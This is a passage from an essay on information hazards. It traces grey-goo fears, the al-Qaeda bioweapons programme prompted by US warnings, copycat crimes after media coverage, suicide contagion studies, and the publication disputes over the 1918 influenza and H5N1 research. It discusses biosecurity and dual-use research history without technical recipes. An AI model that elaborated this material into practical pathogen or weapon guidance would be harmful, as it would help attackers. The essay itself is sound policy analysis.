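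Drexler has tended to blame his readers for this. In a published comment, he called the goo scenarios "popular fantasies" that grew out of quite different statements in his first book. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), the anniversary edition, he blamed a misreading and pointed out that he had explained in 1986 why sensibly designed assemblers would need specially prepared materials and would be harmless. He had explained this, but he had also written the passage about reducing the biosphere to dust, which people unsurprisingly remembered better.

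### Joy's call to give up some research

In April 2000, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. It became one of the most widely cited warnings about technology, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has since drawn on it. Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves. A paper in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) recounts that among his fears was Drexler's, that assemblers would get out of control and consume the living world. He worried about malice as well as accidents, and expected that people in college laboratories would soon be able to design new pathogens.

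Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up research in the most dangerous fields and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Drexler had described the dangers so that people would develop nanotechnology carefully, but Joy used the same dangers to argue that they should stop.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that October. Although he had a reputation as the optimist in the argument, he shared Joy's concerns, and he wrote in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention. He often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible, but he rejected Joy's remedy. He argued that nanotechnology could not be cancelled like a single project, because it results from a drive throughout industry to make things smaller. Stopping whole fields, he added, would also deny treatments to people with cancer and other diseases. And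 if responsible researchers gave up, the work would continue underground, leaving the expertise to "less stable, less responsible practitioners".

Kurzweil did accept narrow limits. He endorsed a proposed Foresight Institute guideline against building anything that could replicate in a natural environment. He also liked a design by Merkle in which replicating machines carry no instructions and must get them from a secure central server, so a stray machine could not multiply.

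He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. People had once feared that these self-copying programs would destroy the networks they spread through, yet he estimated that they did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers did good. He expected the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and answered that society would respond far more vigorously to a deadly threat. That may be so, but the response could still come too late. Software companies learned to deal with viruses through many small attacks, and nobody can learn that way from a replicator that might kill most people the first time. His point about driving work underground is stronger, at least for the biology that worried Joy, because a ban will mostly restrain law-abiding people if a college laboratory has all the necessary equipment.

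Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about research, but neither wanted to keep the public ignorant of the danger. Kurzweil also did not think everything should be published, and in 2005 he and Joy jointly objected to the release of the 1918 influenza virus's genome.

### Smalley's objections

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon, at first admired Drexler. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later said that it had got him started in nanotechnology. Smalley was the main force behind the nanotechnology programme that Rice University announced in 1993. He told Regis at the time that he was "a fan" of Drexler and had given copies of Drexler's books to the university's governors.

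By 2001 Richard Smalley was arguing in *Scientific American* that molecular assemblers could not work. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), by Rudy Baum of *Chemical & Engineering News*, contains four letters in which the two men debated the question. Smalley had originally objected that an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction. He argued that because the fingers would be made of atoms too, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

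Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in cells, position molecules without them. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He pointed out that they work only in water, and that a machine that depends on water can make flesh and wood but not steel or crystalline silicon.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes either. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry, controlled space, and keeping them away from everything else would prevent most unwanted reactions. He referred Smalley to the calculations in *Nanosystems*. Smalley replied that Drexler was living in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want". If a robot arm pushes two molecules together, he wrote, they will react, but usually not in the way the designer wants. He thought controlling the reaction would take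 something very like an enzyme, which would raise the problem of water again.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that wasn't Drexler's. But Smalley's last objection was a good one, because Drexler had only calculations and some parallels in known chemistry, with no working machine to show how many reactions he could control.

### Did fear of the danger turn funders away?

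Drexler thought Smalley's objections were not only about chemistry. In his first letter he told Smalley, "You apparently fear that my warnings of long-term dangers will hinder funding". In *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004), he argued that researchers in many unrelated fields had adopted the word "nanotechnology" for its glamour. Once their leaders had secured public money, he wrote, they tried to exclude the original idea, partly because they feared that public concern about its dangers would interfere with funding. Two years later he wrote that molecular manufacturing had been "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States. He said the organisers of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the multi-billion-dollar federal programme that began in 2001, had taken care not to invite a single speaker on it.

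Some independent evidence supports this. Baum, introducing the letters, wrote that Smalley's objections went "beyond the scientific" and that he believed speculation about dangers threatened public support. Smalley had reason to care about that support because he was a leading advocate of the federal programme. According to a 2004 commentary in The New Atlantis, an earlier version of a nanotechnology funding bill in Congress called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. At a late stage, someone changed this to a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. An official of the industry's trade body, the NanoBusiness Alliance, admitted to a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. If the companies were sure that Drexler was wrong, the study would have been an easy way to prove it,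 although they may also have feared that it would make the idea look respectable.

The rival explanation is that scientists thought assemblers wouldn't work. The dates support this, because critics were dismissing the idea years before the federal programme and Joy's essay. In 1990 the journalist Simson Garfinkel published a critique with the heading "Chemistry says it can't happen". In the early 1990s Kurt Mislow, a chemist at Princeton, told Regis that the idea was "like science fiction", and Calvin Quate of Stanford called Drexler "too far out". Drexler explained the hostility differently in 1992, but he didn't suggest that anyone was worried about grey goo either. He told Eisenhart that scientists often judge a proposal by how it "smells culturally" and distrust anything that causes a fuss. He also said that chemists were used to molecules that drift about and collide, so they dismissed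 structures that would be stable if nothing could bump into them.

The technology's later history also gives little support to the theory that fear held it back. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council reviewed *Nanosystems* and found that the performance of such systems could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". Drexler welcomed the report as a milestone because the committee called for experiments, but it hardly vindicated him. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, written to help a funder decide whether to support work on the subject, still describes a lack of consensus on feasibility. Drexler says the taboo was mainly American, and Japan had committed $185 million to nanotechnology research in 1991, but nobody in Japan has built an assembler either. *Nanotechnology* (1995), an online notebook entry revised in July 2026 by a reader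 who had loved *Engines of Creation*, attributes the failure to the subject itself. Even researchers inspired by Drexler now use methods that are wetter, messier and more like ordinary chemistry.

Doubts about whether assemblers could work are probably enough to explain why the idea got little money. Fear of a public backlash better explains why the idea's opponents wanted it declared impossible instead of unproven, and why the industry lobbied against a study.

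Drexler's promises hurt him, as his warnings did. The Foresight Institute's history calls the grey goo picture "a major impediment" to getting scientists to take him seriously, but it also says that scientists didn't want the public to expect medical miracles they had no idea how to produce. If Drexler had left out "Engines of Destruction", chemists would still have read about machines that cured ageing and turned grass clippings into steak. Some of those promises also helped the field. The New Atlantis argues that Congress was paying for Drexler's vision, whatever the researchers who received the money thought of him.

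### Who was frightened

Smalley ended the exchange by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston, who had been asked to write essays beforehand, and he had read the best thirty. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he found most of the writers deeply worried about them.

Surveys are better evidence of public opinion than thirty prize essays by self-described "nanogeeks". *Armed Resistance*, a feature in *Nature* (Phillips, 2012), cites an analysis of 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan between 2002 and 2009. On average, more than half of the people questioned said they knew "nothing at all" about nanotechnology. Barbara Harthorn, who worked on the analysis, found no sign in her own surveys that the public disliked nanotechnology the way it disliked genetic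 engineering. Most people had heard very little about nanotechnology, though grey goo may have dominated what they had heard. Grey goo probably did more harm among scientists, officials and campaigners, who had heard of it and had reasons to use or disown it.

In 2011 a Mexican group calling itself Individuals Tending Towards Savagery sent a series of letter bombs to universities. One exploded in August at the Monterrey Institute of Technology and Higher Education, injuring two researchers, one severely. In its manifesto, the group predicted that nanotechnology would turn the Earth into grey goo, and Gizmodo reported that the group cited Drexler and Joy as major reasons for its beliefs. Phillips describes other causes, including a strain of anarchism whose followers want to dismantle industrial civilisation, and the political violence in Mexico at the time. The bombers also complained about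 pollution from nanoparticles, so they might well have attacked someone even if they had never read about replicators.

The attackers used ordinary explosives. Drexler's book gave them no technical help, and it could not have helped anyone build a nanotechnological weapon, because nobody knew how to make one. An author deciding whether to publish a warning usually worries about readers who would want to use the weapon, but these readers were horrified by it and attacked the people they thought were building it.

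## Attackers who took an idea from a public source

Unlike the Mexican bombers, some readers may learn of a weapon and decide to get it. There is little evidence of such readers, because attackers seldom record where their ideas came from. One exception is Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, who wrote to a colleague in April 1999 that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept talking about them.

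### A message on a looted computer

The message became public by luck. In the autumn of 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, needed a new computer and paid $1,100 for a desktop and a laptop that someone had stolen from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell. ArtsJournal (2004), summarising his account in *The Atlantic*, reports that al-Zawahiri had been the main user of the desktop, which held nearly a thousand documents going back to 1997. American officials confirmed the files were authentic, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*.

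Al-Zawahiri had sent the message to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, to pass on what he had learned from a book about these weapons. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Al-Zawahiri wrote that, despite the weapons' extreme danger, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". Its enemies, he explained, kept saying that such weapons were simple to make from easily available materials. He had therefore picked up the claim that the weapons were easy to make as well as the claim that they were dangerous, and the first may have mattered more to a group with little money.

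The programme that followed, which al-Qaeda called al-Zabadi (Arabic for "yogurt"), was tiny. Al-Qaeda's leaders approved about $4,000 to start it, according to *Midhat Mursi al-Sayyid ‘Umar* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2011), a profile of the man who ran it. Mursi, an Egyptian chemical engineer known as Abu Khabab, at first earned glowing reports from al-Zawahiri. But he had too few specialists, and suggested using students to get expertise from universities. He also quarrelled with Atef, who accused him of overspending on a family trip to Egypt and refusing to provide receipts. After several months al-Zawahiri dismissed the early work as "wasted effort and money", as quoted in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005).

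Al-Qaeda did no better when it looked for a biologist. It paid Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, to seek supplies in Europe, but he wrote back that he needed more money and had failed to obtain the germ he wanted. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. The next recruit, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. He worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001 shut it down, and Malaysia arrested him that December.

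### The warnings he may have heard

Al-Zawahiri didn't name the officials or journalists he had in mind, and there were many candidates. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) traces how the idea of biological terrorism took hold in Washington in the 1990s, and opens with several versions of the same slogan. A former official of the old American biological weapons programme told a seminar in 1995 that the only questions were when and where terrorists would use such weapons. The staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote in 1996 that an attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "not a matter of 'if' but rather 'when'", and a state health official said much the same on national television in 1998. A Pentagon advisory board also said in 1997 that chemical and biological agents were relatively easy to obtain.

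In April 1997 William Cohen, the Secretary of Defense, described a programme to help 120 American cities prepare for chemical or biological terrorism (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 1997). That November he gave the most memorable warning, when he held up a five-pound bag of sugar on ABC television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Leitenberg calls this greatly exaggerated and says it was the statement al-Zawahiri meant. Pita and Gunaratna say only that it may have been. They also mention an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the sugar turned up in Afghanistan, but their source is an earlier book by Leitenberg, so the allegation doesn't independently support his theory.

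The same publicity also led to defences. In October 1997 Richard Preston published *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York. President Clinton read it, and in April 1998 he called scientists and cabinet members together to discuss the threat. Six months later he signed a budget of about $51 million for a civilian stockpile of medicines and vaccines, according to TIME. Clinton said real attacks, including the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had also influenced him. Some people found this embarrassing, and MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) complained of "an exaggerated response to a work of science fiction". But a stockpile can also help in a natural epidemic, and in 2020 the United States was adding to this one to deal with COVID-19.

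Officials could probably have won support for the stockpile without telling the world that these weapons were easy to make. Leitenberg lists several government scientists and advisers who were explaining the obstacles at the time, which had delayed even state programmes for years. He also reports the usual defence of exaggeration, that governments won't spend money on preparations without it. That may be true of Congress, but it means officials chose the dangerous part of the message to sell the programme. Although it would have been less dramatic on television, Cohen could have said that an attack would be very hard to carry out and that the country should prepare anyway, because the same preparations would help against influenza.

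### Interest without capability

Leitenberg concludes that persistent exaggeration was "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in provoking terrorists' interest in biological weapons. One sentence in one message can't support so strong a conclusion. Al-Qaeda already had a committee on weapons of mass destruction, within a structure formalised in the early 1990s, and bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. The group had also spent a long time looking for nuclear material. Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that frustration with the nuclear effort may have led it to set up a biological one. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, thought the Tokyo attack, which newspapers around the world had covered, had aroused al-Qaeda's interest.

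Al-Zawahiri also had a motive for mentioning the enemy's fears, since he wanted to interest Atef in a new project. But he was writing privately to a man who would have known if the claim was absurd, and he had no reason to flatter American officials. Most likely, al-Qaeda already wanted a weapon that could kill thousands, and the warnings turned its attention to germs and chemicals. If so, the warnings were an attention hazard, because much of the literature he then asked for had been in print for decades.

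How far the group got is less certain. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission, reviewed the intelligence in 2005. Its *Al-Qa’ida in Afghanistan* describes an "extensive, well-organized" biological programme that was further along than analysts had realised before the war. The commission also found that al-Qaeda had only a limited ability to cause mass casualties, and it doubted some of the reports it relied on. Leitenberg studied the declassified letters and found no sign that the group had obtained a dangerous germ. On either view, al-Zawahiri remained interested even after the first few thousand dollars brought disappointing results. The invasion ended the work after about two years, so nobody knows what a longer effort would have produced.

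### Richer groups, few deaths

Other groups had far more to spend. Peter Bergen, an American writer on terrorism, reviewed their record in the CTC Sentinel (2026). Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo attack, had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited scientists. Its nerve gas killed 13 people on crowded underground trains, and its attempts at biological weapons killed nobody. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer in charge of stopping them told Bergen that the explosions were killing people but the chlorine was not. Islamic State, which grew out of that group, once ruled more people than live in New York City and could tax them at will. It made chlorine devices and some weak mustard gas, and Bergen judges its efforts not much more sophisticated than its predecessor's.

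An older count is consistent with this. Wright cites a study of 269 claims that someone had used biological agents during the twentieth century. Only 27 were substantiated cases involving terrorists, and most of those went no further than an interest, a threat or an attempt to acquire something. The study found five cases of use or attempted use. In the one that harmed people, a religious sect contaminated salad bars in Oregon, and nobody died.

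In 2001, in the worst biological attack in the United States, someone posted anthrax to journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government biodefence researcher. Bergen compares him with Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub with guns. The comparison shows why most attackers choose guns, but it is weaker evidence of what a capable person could do, since Leitenberg points out that the sender could have spread the same anthrax far more harmfully. Bergen expects AI and synthetic biology to lower the skill needed for a biological attack, so he doubts that the reassuring record will last.

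The kinds of technology that terrorists usually choose help explain the record. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, also writing in the CTC Sentinel (2026), use the psychological concept of an affordance, something that an object lets its user do. Many affordances are hidden, and terrorists are good at finding ones in ordinary products that the makers never imagined. They prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. They have quickly adopted new ways of reaching an audience, from newspapers to social media, but they rarely develop weapons at the frontier of science. The three scholars base this partly on two lists of what makes a weapon attractive to terrorists, and they admit that nobody has tested either list properly.

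They also describe false affordances, where a tool seems to offer something that it doesn't. Al-Zawahiri's yogurt project is a good example. American officials had publicly described a weapon as simple, and he found that it wasn't when he tried to buy it cheaply. The exaggeration still did harm, because the disappointment led al-Qaeda to look for better scientists. It also wasted little of the group's money, since $4,000 was a small loss to a group that was also preparing the attacks of September 11.

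Bergen quotes the scholars Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, who call terrorists "capable adopters" of technology rather than pioneers. This matters for anyone writing a warning, because adopters need someone to show them what works. Cars and trucks had been common for most of a century before driving into crowds became a frequent form of terrorism in Europe and America. Attackers seem to have lacked the idea, or at least proof that it would work. Ideology may also be part of the explanation, since Islamic State celebrated small attacks that al-Qaeda might have thought beneath it.

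### A television film and a telephone

Copying is easier to see when the act needs no skill. On December 13, 1966, the American network NBC showed *The Doomsday Flight*, a film written by Rod Serling in which a man hides a bomb on an airliner and phones the airline to demand money. The pilots' union had asked NBC not to show it, fearing that unstable viewers would copy the plot.

The first threat reached an airline while the film was still on the air. Four more followed within a day, and the total reached eight by the end of a week, as many as in the whole previous month, according to the Federal Aviation Agency. The numbers are small, but chance is a poor explanation for them. If hoaxers had kept calling independently at the old rate of about two a week, fewer than one week in a thousand would have had eight or more calls. Serling was horrified and said he wished he had written a Western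 about a stagecoach instead.

None of those callers had a bomb. The most successful imitator came more than four years later. In May 1971 a man calling himself Mr Brown told the Australian airline Qantas that there was a bomb on a flight to Hong Kong. To prove that he could make one, he directed the police to a real bomb in an airport locker. Qantas paid him half a million Australian dollars, but there was no bomb on the plane. The police caught Peter Macari, who had seen the film. That year, American aviation officials asked television stations to stop showing it.

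NBC's film did little good to offset this harm. It was entertainment, and it didn't show travellers how to protect themselves. It may have made airlines think harder about extortion, but they were already used to bomb threats.

### Tylenol

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, that someone had poisoned and put back on shop shelves. Officials had to warn the public because thousands of families had the capsules at home, and police drove through the streets with loudspeakers. Investigators later found more poisoned bottles, so the publicity may well have saved lives within days.

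It also prompted imitation. By the end of October, the Food and Drug Administration had received reports of about 270 suspected product tamperings across the country, but it considered only 36 of them to be "hard-core, true tamperings". Many of the other reports came from frightened customers who noticed an odd taste or a loose lid that they would have ignored a month earlier. A count of reports exaggerates copying, because the news that inspires offenders also makes everyone else more watchful. Still, 36 genuine cases in about a month was a striking number for a crime that few people had heard of before.

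The government and the drug companies responded quickly. In November 1982 federal regulators required tamper-resistant packaging for most medicines sold without a prescription, and in 1983 Congress made tampering a federal crime. Manufacturers could have sealed their bottles years earlier, but neither they nor their customers had seen a reason to pay for it. Buyers of master-keyed locks had likewise seen no reason to pay for better security, but unlike them, the drug companies could fix the weakness for everyone within months.

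The poisonings continued despite the seals. In February 1986 a woman in New York State died from a poisoned Tylenol capsule, and Johnson & Johnson, the parent company of Tylenol's manufacturer, stopped selling its non-prescription medicines in capsules. That June, Stella Nickell of Washington State killed her husband for insurance money by poisoning his painkillers. She then put poisoned bottles in shops so that his death would look like the work of a random tamperer, and one of them killed a woman. Nickell was copying the Chicago killer, whose crime in 1982 had made random tampering a believable explanation for a death like her husband's.

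Reporters may not have been able to warn people without inspiring Nickell, because they had to name the product and say that someone had poisoned it. They had less reason to keep the story in the news for weeks after shops had cleared their shelves, when the coverage could no longer protect anyone but could still give people ideas.

### Measuring imitation

Anecdotes about copycats are weak evidence, because some of the people in them would have committed crimes anyway. The best statistical evidence comes from research on suicide, which is common enough for researchers to compare the number of deaths before and after media reports. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., *BMJ*, 2020) combined the results of 20 such studies. After reports that a celebrity had died by suicide, the number of suicides rose by 13% on average, typically over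 about a month. When the reports said how the person had died, suicides by the same method rose by 30%.

These were observational studies, so they can't rule out every other cause. The 30% figure alone doesn't show that the detail led to more deaths, since some people might only have changed their method. But total deaths also rose, so substitution can't explain everything. The researchers found no clear effect from general reporting about suicide, though they had only five studies of it. This suggests that readers respond more to a particular person they can identify with than to the subject itself. An earlier study by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, from 2010, found fewer suicides after articles about people who had got through a crisis without harming themselves. Reporting can do good or harm depending on what it describes, so press guidelines on suicide call for journalists to leave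 out the method and tell readers where to find help.

Research on violence towards other people is less settled. Sherry Towers and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, estimated that each American mass killing with guns made another more likely for about 13 days and led to at least 0.3 further incidents on average. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek (2018) examined mass killings over much the same period and concluded that the apparent clusters could be random. Careful researchers can reach conflicting conclusions because such attacks are much rarer than suicides.

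### From easy acts to hard ones

Applying the 13% figure to biological weapons would be a mistake. Suppose a programme reaches ten million people and one viewer in a million is willing to imitate what it shows. If the act is a telephone call, ten people will call the airlines that week. If it is building a weapon that only one willing person in ten thousand could manage, a thousand such programmes would produce one builder. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why copying is obvious with hoaxes and almost invisible with advanced weapons. An author still can't ignore it, because that one builder might kill more people than all the hoaxers and poisoners together.

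The calculation assumes that one person must have both the motive and the skill. A group can divide them among its members, as al-Zawahiri intended when he told Atef that they should look for a specialist. But Pita and Gunaratna attribute much of al-Qaeda's failure to its unsuccessful attempts to recruit scientists in Pakistan and Indonesia who had access to collections of germs. A public warning could hardly have supplied those scientists, though a sufficiently detailed one might have reduced the need for them.

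Timing also limits the studies of imitation, which test for a rise within days or weeks, while a terrorist group might take years to build a weapon. Al-Zawahiri wrote his message 17 months after Cohen's broadcast, so comparing the weeks before and after the broadcast would not have detected him. The absence of a statistical effect for such attacks is therefore weak evidence that warnings are safe. Only documents like the one from Kabul can provide the missing evidence, and they rarely turn up.

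The imitators in the suicide studies, and most of those in the Tylenol case, were also copying something a real person had done. A warning describes something that may never have happened, so it should be less persuasive. But *The Doomsday Flight* shows that fiction can inspire imitators when the act is easy. For a difficult weapon, a successful attack would probably attract more imitators than any number of articles about the possibility. This is one reason to take Tenet's explanation of al-Qaeda's interest seriously.

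People who lack the skill to copy an attack can still threaten one. In the study that Wright cites, 113 of the 269 claims were hard to classify, but most were hoaxes. Bin Laden seems to have tried something similar on a larger scale. In November 2001, during the American bombing of Afghanistan, he told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons and was keeping them as a deterrent. Al-Qaeda almost certainly had no nuclear weapon, but the WMD Commission records that the claim added to the intelligence agencies' worries. According to the commission, the CIA responded with a report warning of a real possibility that the group could develop a crude nuclear device.

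## Virus research: the disputes over the 1918 influenza, H5N1 and horsepox papers

The American officials who said that germ weapons were easy to make gave their listeners an idea but no details. Virologists often have details to publish, and since 2005 they have had three big public disputes about whether to publish them, over the 1918 influenza virus, a laboratory version of the bird flu virus H5N1, and horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Journals eventually printed the disputed work in all three cases.

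### The 1918 influenza genome

The influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed an estimated 50 million people. In October 2005 *Nature* and *Science* published papers that completed the virus's genetic sequence and reported that scientists had rebuilt the virus in a laboratory.

*Science* had already consulted the heads of three federal health bodies, who all thought that the benefits of publication far outweighed the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* recounts that at the last minute Michael Leavitt, the health secretary, insisted on a review by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board unanimously endorsed publication. It asked only that the papers spell out the benefits to public health, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*,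 said he would have published the papers regardless of the board's decision, because a standing government directive allows unclassified research to be published. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who later chaired the board, has said that he wishes the board had taken more time and that he has "some regrets".

Later that month, Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, who had been warning about engineered pathogens since his 2000 essay, attacked the decision in the *New York Times*. They called the genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction", in a passage quoted by NYU Journalism. They argued that no responsible scientist would publish precise designs for an atomic bomb, and that terrorists with the full sequence might be able to recreate the virus.

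Two senior health officials, Fauci and Gerberding, had already defended publication on the government's behalf in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (2005). They noted that H5N1 had recently killed 60 people in Asia, and they expected the 1918 genes to help scientists recognise dangerous changes in that virus and find targets for drugs and vaccines. They also thought a worldwide ban on such research would be impossible to enforce. As for misuse, they said the techniques were "already accessible to anyone with the will and means".

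That last argument is weaker than it sounds. If the techniques were so widely available, the sequence was the part an attacker lacked, and publishing it created the data hazard. Fauci and Gerberding also compared "certain benefits" with "theoretical risks", although both were predictions. Their argument about H5N1 was better because many laboratories were watching that virus, and officials could not easily know in advance which of them would use the findings.

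The newspaper article was probably an attention hazard, though a small one. The genome was already public, and Kurzweil and Joy told a large general audience that it was a weapon and that terrorists might be able to use it. Al-Zawahiri had become interested in biological weapons after hearing similar warnings. But newspapers had already covered the rebuilt virus, and anyone able to work with a viral genome would have known how to find one. The article could have made a difference mainly to a group that had money and a motive but had not yet thought of influenza. It came too late to affect the decision to publish the genome, but it might have influenced the next decision of this kind. Kurzweil and Joy could have criticised the government's procedure without comparing the genome to a bomb, but fewer people would have read the article.

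### H5N1: a researcher who announced the danger

H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2006 a panel convened by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked for experiments on how it might come to spread more easily. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalls that the panel discussed laboratory safety closely but that worries about misuse "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. NIH then funded Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Each produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

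Fouchier described his virus publicly before any journal had published the work. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) reports that at a conference in Malta in September 2011, he called the result "very bad news, indeed" and said the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. In November he told *Science* that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

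By then NSABB had the manuscripts. Its members reviewed them for five and a half weeks, and on November 21 recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never asked for such a restriction before. The recommendation became public on December 20, and the *New York Times* soon ran an editorial headlined "An Engineered Doomsday" (The Intercept, 2022).

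On December 21 Fouchier said that the threat was "not as big as everybody thinks" and that recreating the virus would take a large, highly skilled team (*Killer flu virus threat over-hyped* (2011)). This didn't contradict what he had said in November, since a virus can be both very dangerous and very hard to make. But at a meeting in Washington in February 2012 he also changed his description of the virus itself, saying that it did not yet spread like seasonal or pandemic flu and that none of the ferrets that caught it through the air had died. He did not reply when *Science* asked him about the discrepancy. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had paid for both projects, said the change was mostly a clearer explanation of old data.

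Fouchier complained that journalists had made it sound as if the virus would "spread like wildfire" if it escaped. Some of them had exaggerated, but he had also presented the result as alarming. A scientist who does this may get attention, and may then have to persuade officials that the result is safe to print. Few outsiders could tell which account to believe, because hardly anyone had read the manuscripts.

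### Nobody to receive the missing pages

NSABB had chosen the usual compromise of giving the warning without the details. It wanted everyone to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain until then. But people looking for dangerous changes in wild viruses would need the details, and the government had no way to get them to those people.

The journals refused to commit themselves until it did. The New Atlantis quoted Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, as saying that his decision would depend heavily on a "written, transparent plan" for supplying the omitted information to legitimate researchers. Officials promised to set up secure access for people with a legitimate need, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissible research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012). John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of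 Maryland, was frustrated because his group had studied a similar case about five years earlier and told the board that it would need such a system. Keim said it was "not our job" to work out how to distribute sensitive findings.

Fouchier's team listed those who ought to see the full results and counted more than 100 organisations and probably 1,000 experts. Fouchier thought a secret would leak once more than ten people knew it. He had an interest in finding redaction impractical, but the size of the list was a real problem. By comparison, Google's Project Zero usually has to inform only one company, and Breit's wartime committee circulated fission papers to only a few physicists in one country.

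*The fight over flu* (Fouchier, Osterhaus and Steinbruner, 2012), published in *Nature* that January, presented ten experts' suggestions for resolving the H5N1 dispute. Steinbruner wanted an international committee, ideally under the World Health Organization (WHO), to decide who could read the full papers. Readers would see them only on a screen, and a database would record who had looked. He wanted to keep national-security officials from dominating the process, because they would vet scientists by citizenship and might exclude the countries where H5N1 was killing people. Kwok-Yung Yuen, a microbiologist in Hong Kong, supported redaction to allow time for stockpiling drugs and vaccines. He proposed giving the genetic warning signs to the laboratories in WHO's surveillance network once their directors had signed confidentiality agreements. Fouchier and his colleague Ab Osterhaus argued that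 one country should not settle the matter for everyone.

These schemes look workable, but none could be ready in a few weeks. Steinbruner admitted that his would take time and need every country's agreement, and he proposed a temporary WHO committee in the meantime. The schemes also would not have reduced the risk of an accidental release, which depends on laboratories' precautions rather than on what journals print. In the same collection, Lynn Klotz and Ed Sylvester assumed a 1% yearly chance of an escape from any one laboratory and calculated a 34% chance each year of at least one escape from the 42 laboratories they had counted. Their 1% rested on only three known escapes, so the 34% is very rough.

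Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board in March that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to release the data selectively at short notice. American and Dutch export rules were both obstacles, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. Redaction also threatened a 2011 WHO agreement under which countries shared flu viruses and information. Officials in places such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined farmers, suspected that restricted data would be withheld from them. Keim concluded that everyone hated redaction, including the government, "because they couldn't figure out how to do it".

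### The board changes its mind

In February a WHO meeting in Geneva, attended mostly by flu researchers, recommended that the journals print both papers in full. NIH then asked NSABB to look at revised manuscripts. The board met on March 29 and 30, began with two hours of silent reading, and later questioned Fouchier. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper, whose virus came from a less dangerous strain, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's.

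According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board's majority thought that the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, that the data might improve surveillance, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority considered Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that existing surveillance could make quick use of it, and thought it might draw attention away from more important changes in wild viruses. Outside experts also disagreed. Tom Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre, had written to the *New York Times* that the work would probably change surveillance very little. Peter Doherty and Paul Thomas thought full publication would not significantly increase a "vanishingly small" risk, according to BioMed Central's *Transmissible H5N1* (2012).

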